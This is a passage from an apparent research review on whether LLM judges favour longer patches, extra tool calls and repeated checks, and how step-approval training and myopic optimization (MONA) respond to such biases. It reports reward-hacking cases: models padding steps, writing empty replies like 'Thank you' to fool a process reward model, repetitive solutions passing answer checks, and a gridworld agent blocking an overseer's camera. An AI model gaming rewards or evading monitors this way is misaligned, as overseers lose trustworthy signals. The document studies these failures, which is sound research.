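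The success of the new instructions suggests that how a judge scores larger edits depends partly on what its developer asks for, and developers ask for different things. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair system whose judge predicts whether a human engineer would accept a patch. Its designers added the judge partly because a patch can pass its tests and still contain extra stylistic changes that engineers dislike. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Comments on style and complexity went into the feedback but did not count against the patch. The repair system's judge might therefore reject a working but bloated patch that Shen and colleagues' reviewers would accept.

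Shen and colleagues did not vary the size of patches, but they found that current models still often misjudge them. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed the same 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, at three levels of effort. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even though the models could read the repository and run their own tests.

### How judges differ from developers

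In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared judges with the people who had asked for the code. Their method, TRACE, covers code completion, chat and edits. They tested 13 judges on about 500 pairs of answers in each setting. For the edits, a developer had highlighted code, written an instruction and chosen between two models' versions. The median difference between the two versions was nine lines, compared with 123 in chat.

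The judges predicted these choices poorly. Mittal and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and excluded cases where the judge's choice changed with the order. On the remaining edits, the best judge agreed with the developer 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest agreement rates were 68% for completion and 67% for chat.

People did not agree much better about edits. When annotators reviewed 30 of the pairs, their majority choice matched the developer's in two-thirds of cases. In *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found weak agreement on whether patches were valid, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.307. Agreement improved significantly when the evaluators shared a good rubric. One developer's choice is therefore an uncertain standard for evaluating a model judge.

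To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues built a list of ten rubric items for each setting. GPT-4o proposed ways the paired answers differed, and three engineers wrote down why they preferred one answer to the other in 30 examples per setting. A language model merged the two sets of suggestions. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair had more of each quality, or marked them as equal.

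The researchers used these marks to predict choices with logistic regression, fitting one model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's. Each item i receives a coefficient β_i, which measures how strongly it pushes the choice toward the answer that has more of it. The gap between a judge J and the human developers H is

β_J,i − β_H,i.

A positive gap means the judge gives a quality more weight than developers do. If the gap is +0.36, having more of that quality multiplies an answer's odds of winning by a factor about 1.4 times as large with the judge as with developers.

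In chat, several judges gave too much weight to "Code Explanation and Clarity", by 0.36 for GPT-5, 0.33 for o3-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for Skywork Critic, a model trained for judging. Mittal and colleagues summarize this as judges preferring longer explanations and people preferring shorter ones. The item refers to clear and detailed explanations, so it measures length only indirectly. The judges were instructed not to let length influence the verdict, but they evidently still preferred detail.

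For edits, the researchers found six gaps between individual judges and developers that they considered statistically detectable.

| Judge | Rubric item for edits | Gap from developers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Explicitness and Clarity | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Explicitness and Clarity | −0.43 |
| Skywork Critic | Explicitness and Clarity | +0.49 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Data and Type Management | +0.38 |
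| GPT-4o | Conformance to Standards | +0.36 |
| Skywork Critic | Modularity and Abstraction | +0.35 |

"Explicitness and Clarity", which covers detailed documentation and explicit code, is the item closest to a preference for comments. The paper's example contrasts a commented line that has a descriptive variable name with an uncommented line that names the variable "a". Two judges gave this item less weight than developers did, and one gave it more. No judge differed detectably from developers on brevity or error handling.

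Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges undervalue clarity in edits. They suggest that judges look for a correct and minimal change, while developers also want an edit to make the code more readable. This explanation is an interpretation, and it gets little support from the brevity results, which show no detectable gap.

The individual gaps for edits are also weak evidence. Thirteen judges and ten items make 130 comparisons, and with 95% intervals, six or seven of them would show a gap by chance even if no judge differed from developers. Edits had six gaps. Chat had 13 and completion had 16, which are harder to explain by chance.

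TRACE also cannot show whether judges prefer longer edits in absolute terms, because it measures the gap between a judge's preferences and developers' preferences. If both favoured the longer edit to the same degree, the gap would be zero. Developers' preferences may also not reflect how good an edit is.

### Added tests and changed lines

No study has measured the effect of size alone. Faros found a modest correlation between over-scoring and the number of files a patch touched, but reported no experiment that varied the number of files. The patches given to AI21's judge differed in several ways at once. Zhao and colleagues included repairs in their experiment, but they changed the label on an answer without changing the code.

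There is even less evidence on added tests. Zhao and colleagues had judges compare unit tests, but as standalone answers rather than as additions to a patch. The scaffolding results are also a poor guide, because many projects expect a bug fix to come with a test. A judge may therefore treat a new test as part of the task but nine log lines as a distraction.

A fair experiment would need tests whose value is known. A researcher could plant small faults in the patched code and record which tests catch them. The judge would then see three versions of the same working patch: one with no new test, one with a test that catches faults the existing tests miss, and one with a renamed copy of an existing test. The judge would show length bias if it scored the version with the copy above the version with no new test, and it would make the opposite error if it scored the version with the useful test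 below the version with no new test.

Changed lines need a different comparison, because a larger diff may also produce better or worse code. A researcher could write two patches that behave identically, one changing a single condition and the other rewriting the function around it without making it clearer. The researcher could also show the judge the two finished files without the original, to test whether its scores depend on the size of the diff or on the resulting code.

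### Why padded programs and padded patches fare differently

Padding made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient in Moon and colleagues' study but made Faros's judge stricter. The quality of the underlying code doesn't explain the difference, because padding made Gemini more lenient toward wrong programs too, and Faros's patches were also failures. The amount of padding alone doesn't explain it either, because larger additions generally made Gemini more lenient and Faros's judge stricter.

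Scope is the best-supported explanation. Moon and colleagues asked whether a program was correct, which an unused function does not change. Faros's judge had criteria about staying within the task, and its scores fell most on those. Faros could test this further by recalculating the scores without those criteria to see whether the loss disappears.

The kind of padding may matter as well. Unlike an unused function, an error-handling wrapper can change what happens when something goes wrong, so a judge might mark it down for reasons unrelated to scope. The comments in Faros's experiment had almost no effect on scores. That result fits both explanations, since comments don't run and don't make a patch do anything beyond its task.

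The judges may also differ from one another. GPT-4o became slightly stricter when Moon and colleagues added one unused function, so results vary even for whole programs. Faros confirmed the halo with two judge models but does not say whether both scored the padded patches.

TRACE offers a partial check because it used the same judges in every setting. Compared with developers, GPT-5 gave more weight to detailed explanations in chat (+0.36) and less weight to explicitness and clarity in code completion (−0.50). In edits, there was no detectable gap between GPT-5 and developers on explicitness and clarity. The comparison is rough because the rubric items are not identical across settings, but it suggests that the weight a model gives to detail can change with the kind of work it is judging.

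## Do judges favour more tool calls and repeated checks?

A needless tool call often doesn't show in the result, so a judge can notice it only by reading the trajectory, the full record of the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that judges often reward agents for needless calls. This is the most direct claim of length bias in tool use so far, but they do not report how often it happens.

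Other experiments show that some judges can find redundant steps when told to look for them, which is a different ability from ranking a shorter run above a longer one. No known study has measured how often a judge prefers a run because it contains an extra check.

### Plan-RewardBench

Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same request and the same tools, and the evaluator has to pick the better one. The pairs belong to four families of tasks:

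- Safety refusal (51 pairs), where the agent should decline a harmful request.
- Tool irrelevance or unavailability (275 pairs), where no available tool helps and the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't do what the user wants.
- Complex planning (484 pairs), where the agent has to combine several steps.
- Error recovery (361 pairs), where a tool fails or returns nothing useful.

About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered runs by various models. The rest contain deliberately introduced faults, such as an unnecessary call or a dropped user constraint.

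LLM judges also produced the labels. A panel of three scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its family, and the researchers took the median. They reviewed cases where the scores were far apart or the judges disagreed about a serious fault, and discarded those that stayed unclear. A judge then compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it confirmed the label.

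Two people independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for tool irrelevance and ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety refusal. Wang and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with the labels. That rate matters because a bias common to all LLM judges could have affected the labels too.

The researchers also controlled for length. In the tool-irrelevance family, the better trajectories average 1,363 tokens and the worse ones 1,358, including about 1,000 tokens of tool descriptions that both versions share. An evaluator that always chose the longer trajectory would probably do little better than chance. Safety refusal is an exception, with averages of 1,219 and 2,233. Trajectories of equal length can still contain different numbers of calls, because a short call can take up less space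 than a paragraph of direct answer.

### Tasks where no tool helps

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators. Six were reward models that score each trajectory separately, and the trajectory with the higher score wins. Three were reward models trained to compare two trajectories and write a critique. The other 12 were general language models, which also compared two trajectories. These last 15 models saw each pair in both orders. Accuracy on the tool-irrelevance pairs was as follows.

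| Kind of evaluator | Number tested | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that score one trajectory | 6 | 54.73% | 61.96% | 66.91% |
| Reward models that compare two | 3 | 61.15% | 64.71% | 69.10% |
| General LLM judges | 12 | 50.45% | 61.36% | 75.55% |

Gemini 3 Flash did best and GPT-5 came second with 69.73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two weakest judges, Llama-3.2-8B and Kimi-K2-Thinking, were within the margin of error of guessing on the 275 pairs.

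In their analysis of errors on these tasks, Wang and colleagues write that judges often penalise efficient, direct answers and reward unnecessary calls. They call this "effort bias" and suggest that judges have learned to treat more tool use as more helpful. An agent could then raise its score by calling irrelevant tools.

This claim rests on the researchers' reading of individual cases. They do not say how many errors they read, how many showed the pattern or which judges made them.

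The accuracy figures cannot fill this gap, because a needless call is only one of several faults in these pairs. Some of the rejected agents invented results or refused harmless requests. The main fault was claiming to have used a tool without calling it, which gets the rubric's lowest score of 1, while an unnecessary call gets 3. The example Wang and colleagues print for this family contains no tool call. A user asks about a storm in Tampa Bay, but the agent only has tools for finding wallpapers. Both responses wrongly offer to look up the weather, and the worse one also asks which weather website the user prefers.

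A judge with a strong effort bias could have the same accuracy as a judge with none. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs, one option is worse because it includes a needless call. A judge that wrongly prefers that option in 70% of those pairs, but is right about 70% of the others, has an accuracy of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%. A judge that is right about 62% of every kind of pair has the same accuracy without the bias.

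Wang and colleagues could probably measure the bias from the verdicts they already have. Their rubric flags unnecessary tool use, so they could select the pairs where that was the rejected run's only fault and count how often each judge chose the rejected run.

### Repeated calls in longer tasks

The planning family's rubric treats a call as redundant if an earlier successful call already returned the needed information and the agent calls the same tool again with equivalent inputs. Repeating a call is not redundant if the earlier one failed or the user asked for a refresh. One or two redundant calls lower an otherwise perfect score from 5 to 4.

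In one printed pair, an agent adds 5, 10 and 15 and gets 30. In the worse version, it later adds the same numbers again, although nothing has changed.

Redundant calls and partly completed tasks are the most common faults among rejected planning runs. On the easier single-turn tasks, eleven of the twelve general judges chose the better run more than 72% of the time. This suggests that they don't strongly prefer repeated calls, but it doesn't rule out a weaker preference, because the planning runs mix redundancy with other faults. On the 73 hardest multi-turn pairs, GPT-5 scored 45.82% and Gemini 3 Flash 47.53%, no better than guessing, though they were the two best judges on tool irrelevance.

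Wang and colleagues also write that judges tend to reward an agent for trying again after an error, even when it repeats the failed call exactly. In their example, a drawing tool returns only the heading of an image file, and the agent repeats the same request instead of trying another tool that could return the picture's data. They give no count of such cases, as with effort bias.

### Why errors on long runs are a separate finding

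Accuracy also fell as trajectories became longer. It was fairly stable below about 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. The general judges' accuracy fell most steeply, probably because they had to read two long trajectories at once.

Wang and colleagues found a different pattern when they grouped pairs by number of turns. Average accuracy rose from 58.5% for runs of up to 5 turns to 68.3% for 16 to 20 turns, then fell to 57.5% for runs of 31 turns or more, so difficulty did not rise steadily with the number of turns.

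None of this shows that judges prefer long runs, because Wang and colleagues do not report how often a mistaken judge had picked the longer run. A judge with a length bias would make most of its mistakes by picking the longer run, whereas a judge that loses track of two long trajectories would err in both directions. Average accuracy could be almost unchanged by a length bias in a set matched for length, because the judge would do better on pairs where the better run is longer and worse on the others.

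### BabelJudge's test with repeated steps

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a more direct test. It takes a run known to be good and appends redundant copies of its steps. The judge then compares the original with the padded version, once in each order. Nobody needs to label the pairs, because the padded version does the same work and adds only waste.

The test is an extension of one for written answers, in which KC appended repeated sentences. The measure for text is

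v = |{j ∈ J_pad : j.choice = perturbed}| / |J_pad|.

J_pad is the set of all verdicts on padded pairs, and the numerator counts those that chose the padded ("perturbed") version. KC defines "trajectory-length bias" as the same rate computed on agent runs with repeated steps.

KC has published results only for text, and they come from a single judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The judge gave 40 verdicts in each language, covering ten reference answers, two amounts of padding and two orders. It preferred the padded answer in 3 verdicts in English (7.5%), 7 each in Arabic and Swahili (17.5%), and 10 in Hindi (25%). KC acknowledges that these samples are too small for stable estimates.

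These rates don't show a general preference for length. A judge that chose at random and never called a tie would pick the padded answer half the time, and this one picked it much less often. Some of its mistakes were probably noise, since its verdict on an English pair was the same in both orders only 63% of the time. KC's overall reliability score lowers a judge's rating for verbosity only when v exceeds 50%, so none of the four results led to a penalty.

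The figures are also a poor guide to other judges, because the judges Soumik tested differed widely. There are no results from any judge for agent runs.

Anyone who runs the trajectory test should report ties separately, because a judge that called every pair a tie would have a v of zero even though it missed the wasted steps every time. The format of the trajectory may also matter. KC's software can show the judge either a compact list of calls, where an exact repeat is easy to spot, or a full record that includes the agent's reasoning. The agent's explanation for checking again could make a useless repeat look careful.

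### Can judges find a redundant step?

In another group of experiments, judges have to find faulty or unnecessary steps. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a refund desk where the correct procedure is known. A script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. Mohammadi changed one step at a time to create 50 runs with each of six types of fault, and added 100 correct runs.

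None of the six types adds a redundant check to an otherwise complete run. In the closest one, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, which is a required step. A judge may therefore penalize the run for the missing step and not for the repeat.

When told to check each step, Qwen2.5 14B flagged all 50 of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones. The instructions helped because they included an example of a fault, which was looking up the order a second time instead of looking up the policy. Mohammadi then showed the model the same steps but told it to report a fault only if the final reply gave a reason to, and it flagged 6 of the 50.

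Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 handle 60 requests as the agent. A rule-based checker found no fault in 47 of these runs. The judge that checked each step flagged four of the 47, and all four contained a repeated call. But the agent had escalated the case more than once in 25 of the 47 runs, so the judge must have passed at least 21 of those 25. The judge only decided whether each run was faulty, so we don't know whether it would have ranked these runs above shorter ones. Qwen2.5 was also judging its own work, which may have made it lenient.

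A small change to Mohammadi's simulation could supply the missing test of whether judges favour repeated checks. A second eligibility check straight after the first would return the same answer and would not change the outcome. A judge could then choose between the original run and the one with the extra check.

In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) inserted unneeded steps into correct runs and asked five models to identify the inefficient steps. On one of their two datasets, accuracy ranged from 55.67% for Llama 3.1 8B to 90.24% for o3-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 86.08%. Accuracy also counts every necessary step that the judge does not flag, so a score of 90% does not mean that the judge found 90% of the inserted steps.

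Mohammadi's results show why judges should also be tested on necessary steps. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs at the refund desk and all of the correct ones.

### Scores for each step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to step approval. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral) or −1 (wrong or harmful). They gave 0 to a redundant restatement and −1 to repeating a failed action without changing the approach. Twenty models then labelled the same steps.

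The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two models and found that both gave +1 too often. Neutral steps were the hardest to recognise, and the models often labelled them as useful. The researchers suggest this is partly because the value of such a step may become clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores a document it retrieved.

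A judge that gives +1 to steps worth 0 will overrate a run with many such steps. But these results do not show how often the models did this for redundant steps, because the neutral label also covers unavoidable failures (such as a dead link) and steps whose effect is unclear.

Fan and colleagues also used the labels to choose the best of eight runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. For all five models they tried, choosing the run with the highest share of approved steps worked better than choosing the one with the most approved steps.

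| Model | Correct when choosing the most approved steps | Correct when choosing the highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1% | 54.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so each gap is only two to four tasks. The direction of the gaps still makes sense, because a longer run has more steps to approve. If the developer scores a run by adding up the approvals, longer runs tend to score higher even if the judge labels every step correctly.

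### Redundant in hindsight

Experiments on redundant checks also need a fair definition of redundancy. Kim and colleagues ask a model which pieces of evidence are needed to reach the final answer, and treat the rest as unnecessary. This method would often count a passing test as unnecessary because the answer follows without it, even though the test may have been worth running.

The instructions in *ATTNPO* (2026) have the same problem, though they concern reasoning steps rather than tool calls. They tell the judge that the final result is correct and that verifying already correct reasoning is usually redundant. But the agent did not know its reasoning was correct when it decided to verify it.

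*CARE-PO* (2026) uses a better standard. It counts a repeated verification as a wasted call if the result had already been confirmed, which the agent could have known. The judge instructions in *Efficient Agents* (2025) likewise distinguish identical repeats, which deserve a heavy penalty, from variations that bring further progress.

Instructions like these tell a judge to penalise waste, so its verdicts do not show what it would favour without them. These judges also read steps after the results are recorded, whereas a judge that approves steps must decide before they run. No known experiment stops a run just before a second check and asks a judge whether to run the check or move on.

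## What would training on step approval teach an agent if the judge favoured length?

If a judge favours length, an agent trained on its step approval would learn to make edits that are too large. If the judge also ignores how long checks take, the agent would keep checking when it should stop, and it might become too cautious. Myopic optimization, which trains each step only on its own reward, doesn't prevent any of these errors, but it does remove the incentive to take more steps to collect more approvals.

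These predictions come from simple models with invented numbers, except where the text names an experiment. They assume that training works perfectly, so the agent learns to choose whatever the judge scores highest. Some judges favour longer work and others favour shorter work, so the predictions show what would follow from a given bias, not how common that bias is.

### How large an edit becomes

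Suppose that an edit with l changed lines saves this many minutes of later work, after subtracting its own cost:

w(l) = a·l − b·l²/2.

The first line of an edit is worth about *a* minutes, and each further line is worth *b* minutes less than the one before. The best size is *l* = *a*/*b* lines, where one more line would add nothing. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.02, that is 50 lines, and the whole edit is worth 25 minutes.

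Now suppose the judge overrates every edit by β minutes per line. The agent learns to maximize w(l) + β·l, which peaks at (a + β)/b. If β is 0.3, the edit grows from 50 to 65 lines. Its worth falls from 25 to 22.75 minutes, but the judge's score rises from 40 to 42.25, so a developer who watched only the score would think training was going well.

The edit exceeds its best size by β/b lines, so the same bias does more damage when b is small, which is when making an edit somewhat longer or shorter than its best size barely changes its worth. The following three kinds of edit all have a best size of 50 lines, and the judge overrates each by 0.3 minutes per line.

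| How fast worth falls away from the peak | a | b | Size after training | Worth at 50 lines | Worth after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0.1 | 53 lines | 125 | 124.55 |
| Moderately | 1 | 0.02 | 65 lines | 25 | 22.75 |
| Slowly | 0.25 | 0.005 | 110 lines | 6.25 | −2.75 |

In the last row, each surplus line does little harm, but the agent adds so many that making no edit would have been better. Comments and extra tests may fit this case, since adding one more rarely hurts much. A fix to a single faulty condition is probably closer to the first row.

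Only the slope of the bias near the best edit size affects training. The agent's edits stay at 50 lines if the judge gives every edit the same bonus, or if the bonus stops growing at 40 lines. An experiment that compares a 10-line patch with a 200-line patch could therefore find a preference that would have no effect on training. Comparing edits close to the best size would be more informative.

A judge can also be biased against length. With β = −0.3, the edit shrinks to 35 lines and loses the same 2.25 minutes. Faros's judge, which lowered its scores when scaffolding was added, would push an agent toward edits that are too short if it lowered them by more than the scaffolding reduced the edit's real value.

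Smaller steps do not help. If the agent may add only five lines at a time, and the judge rates each addition by what it contributes plus 0.3 minutes per line, every addition up to line 65 scores above zero and the next one scores below, so the agent again stops at 65 lines.

### When the agent stops checking

In the earlier example, the right number of two-minute checks was two. A judge that ignores the time they take scores successive checks at 9.6, 2.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The scores keep falling but never reach zero, the score for stopping, so a perfectly trained agent would never stop checking.

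A real judge might round the fourth score down to zero, and training would then favour neither checking nor stopping. Without rounding, even a tiny difference can matter. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for GRPO that subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts run a check that scores 0.02 and four stop and score 0. The checks receive +1 and the stops −1, exactly as they would if the check had scored 9.6.

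If the agent is also rewarded for finishing, the myopic agent stops checking when that reward is larger than the score for the next check.

| Reward for finishing | Checks the agent runs if all of them pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 |

A finishing reward of 2 leads to the right number of checks because it equals the time penalty that the judge left out. This works only if all checks take about the same time. If some take two seconds and others ten minutes, no single finishing reward is right for both.

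The finishing reward would not stop an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from running all the checks first, because the agent could still collect the same reward afterwards. The delay would discourage the checks only if the agent discounted later rewards heavily.

A judge that rewards the appearance of diligence might instead give every rerun of the same test a score of 1, however often the test has passed. The agent would then stop only if the score for finishing were higher than 1.

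### Why the agent may become too cautious

An agent often has to choose between acting now and taking a precaution first, such as asking the user a question. Suppose that acting now carries a probability q of a mistake that takes H minutes to repair. The precaution removes this risk but delays the work by D minutes. Acting now is better if

q·H < D.

If a mistake takes 60 minutes to repair and the precaution takes 10, the agent should act without the precaution whenever the risk of the mistake is below 1 in 6.

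Suppose the judge estimates the risk correctly but counts only a tenth of the delay. It will then prefer acting now only if the risk is below 1 in 60. When the risk is between 1 in 60 and 1 in 6, training teaches the agent to take precautions that use more time than they save. At a risk of 5%, for example, asking first takes 10 minutes and saves an average of 3 minutes of repairs.

A judge might make this error because the risk is often visible in the action itself, such as a command that deletes a directory, while the delay caused by a question comes later, when the user is away from the keyboard or the answer leads to another question. No one has shown that judges weigh risk and delay this way. A judge that overlooked risks would make an agent reckless instead.

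Myopic optimization makes the judge's estimate of delay more important. Farquhar and colleagues deducted 0.01 points for every step their agent took in a gridworld, a simulated room made of squares. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts all five deductions against a precaution that makes four further steps necessary. Myopic optimization counts only the deduction for the precaution itself, unless the overseer's approval takes the other four into account.

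The same judge does no harm when mistakes take long enough to repair. If the repair takes 600 minutes, a 5% risk of needing it adds 30 minutes on average, so the 10-minute precaution is right whether or not the judge's score accounts for the delay.

### Taking more steps to collect more approvals

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent maximizes the sum of its step rewards, so it can gain by taking more steps even if the judge scores each one fairly. Suppose the judge would give 8 points to one 50-line edit and 3 points to each of five 10-line edits that together do the same work. Splitting the edit earns 15 points instead of 8. The agent could also leave a small mistake in an edit, which lowers its score from 7 points to 6, and then earn another 5 for fixing it.

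Myopic optimization removes this motive. The agent first chooses between a full edit for 8 points and a partial edit for 3, and the points for the other four parts do not count. Leaving the mistake in also scores lower, at 6 points instead of 7. But the agent will still take an unnecessary step if that step by itself scores more than finishing does, so the checking problem remains.

Summing rewards caused problems long before language models. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies shaping rewards, which designers add to guide an agent while it learns. In lecture slides on the paper, which have the same title, Klassen (2016) illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. A designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back now earn 2 − 1 =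 1 point, so repeating them forever gives a higher total than reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in a 1998 experiment, which Klassen quotes. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot rewarded for getting the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score.

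### Rewarding improvement

Ng and colleagues' solution is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should reflect how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each move toward the goal. Moving back therefore costs 3 points, and a round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as it did before the designer added anything.

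Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Each move adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next move subtracts it. Over the whole run, all the potentials cancel except the first state's, so Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in that state, so their order doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

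This is why a judge should rate improvement rather than the quality of a step or of the work so far. Rerunning a test that always gives the same result changes neither the code nor what the agent knows, so with γ = 1 the reward for improvement is Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. Adding a bug and then removing it also earns zero in total. A judge asked whether running tests is good practice might approve every rerun.

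However, the judge has to give the same rating when nothing has changed. If it rates a transcript with two passing runs of the same test as more promising than a transcript with one, it will reward the rerun.

The proof also depends on the agent counting its later rewards. Suppose the judge overrates each state by 0.3 minutes for every line the agent has added. The edit then earns a bonus of 19.5 minutes if it adds 65 lines and 15 if it adds 50. With γ = 1, the theorem requires every run to end in the same final state, which has one fixed potential, so finishing the run subtracts whatever bonus the edit earned. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning counts this loss and prefers 50 lines. A myopic agent ignores it and chooses 65.

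Potential-based shaping and myopic optimization can both stop an agent from padding its work with extra steps. But a myopic agent doesn't get shaping's protection against a badly chosen potential, so the approval it is trained on has to be accurate.

The myopic agent needs no such protection when approval is accurate. If Φ(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from s, the combined reward averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one, so the agent can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues proved a matching result for MONA, their method for combining myopic optimization with step approval. The agent learns an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of continuing optimally, and does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value of continuing as that expert would.

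### What happened when researchers summed step scores

*Stop Summation* tested the effect of adding up step scores on mathematics problems. Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on solutions in which people had marked the correctness of each step, then used its scores to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. The models wrote their solutions without tools, and the scores measured whether a step was right, not how much it would help later. The experiment is therefore evidence about summation, not about step approval as a whole.

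With ordinary summation, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

In the published example, a model had to rotate a complex number around a point. Its answer had three planning steps and six solution steps, some of which were wrong. Each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later scores, because a step may influence what follows. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps received negative credits, including the first, which had a good score of its own but came before the errors. The update made planning more likely and solving less likely, and models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything.

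The reward model gave high scores to one kind of step, not simply to long answers, and summing the scores rewarded writing only such steps. Cheng and colleagues add that learning a high-scoring pattern is not always harmful. Some patterns, such as checking and backtracking, can improve a model's reasoning.

A different choice made the models write too few steps. A training method judges whether an answer is better than usual by comparing its reward with a baseline taken from other answers to the same problem. Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward for every step, so answers with more steps lost more. If two answers each earn 0.6 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step, the one with three steps keeps 0.3 and the one with six keeps nothing. The models eventually wrote their whole solution as one step with an excessive number of tokens. A penalty on the number of steps can thus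 bring back the size problem by making each step longer.

Their remedy was to value an answer by its worst step:

value = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the step scores. The worst step and those before it share this value as their credit, and later steps receive zero. In the rotation example, where a softened version of the rule was used, all nine steps received negative credit and the first wrong one received the most.

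Under the minimum rule, an extra step can never raise the value of an answer. If three steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, adding a fourth that scores 0.7 raises the sum from 2.1 to 2.8 but leaves the minimum at 0.4. But if the judge favours long steps, the agent can still raise the minimum by padding its lowest-scoring step. The rule may also encourage caution, because one bold step with a low score sets the value of the whole run. Cheng and colleagues did not test either effect.

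With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and average accuracy reached 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. By update 270, however, the model was exploiting the scores in another way. It wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the reward model scored these highly because it could not detect that no solution would follow. Adding known correct answers for about a tenth of the problems reduced this exploitation and raised accuracy to 53.3%.

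Checking final answers against known ones did not always prevent padding. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. A program that checked only the answer marked them as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their measure of repetition did not detect.

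In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that step scores are more open to padding than scores for whole answers. They cite a set of marked solutions in which the standard deviation of length was 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for trajectories. This shows that step lengths vary, but not that a reward model prefers longer steps, so Cheng and colleagues' training runs are better evidence that step scores can go wrong.

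### Why a consistent bias does more harm than noise

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not stop single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward. In their programming task, an agent could have written code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. Myopic optimization does not prevent this because the hack needs no preparation in earlier steps. An oversized edit that gets a high score from the judge is the same kind of problem.

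They show formally that the agent keeps an incentive to influence its current approval. They also warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step hacking more likely. For example, an agent could win approval for a third check by giving a persuasive reason for it, even if the check would not earn approval on its own. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This would help a judge that misses padding in a 500-line edit, but not one that favours every added line.

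Their experiment with inaccurate approval used the gridworld mentioned above. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. To create the approval, the researchers calculated how valuable each state was for an agent that behaved as intended, then added random errors that averaged zero.

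With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone, but it did so less consistently as errors in the approval grew. An agent that looked several steps ahead could compensate for these errors. Even when they were large, it did well at some planning horizon without blocking the camera. But very inaccurate approval led to more blocking than no approval at all, though agents without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

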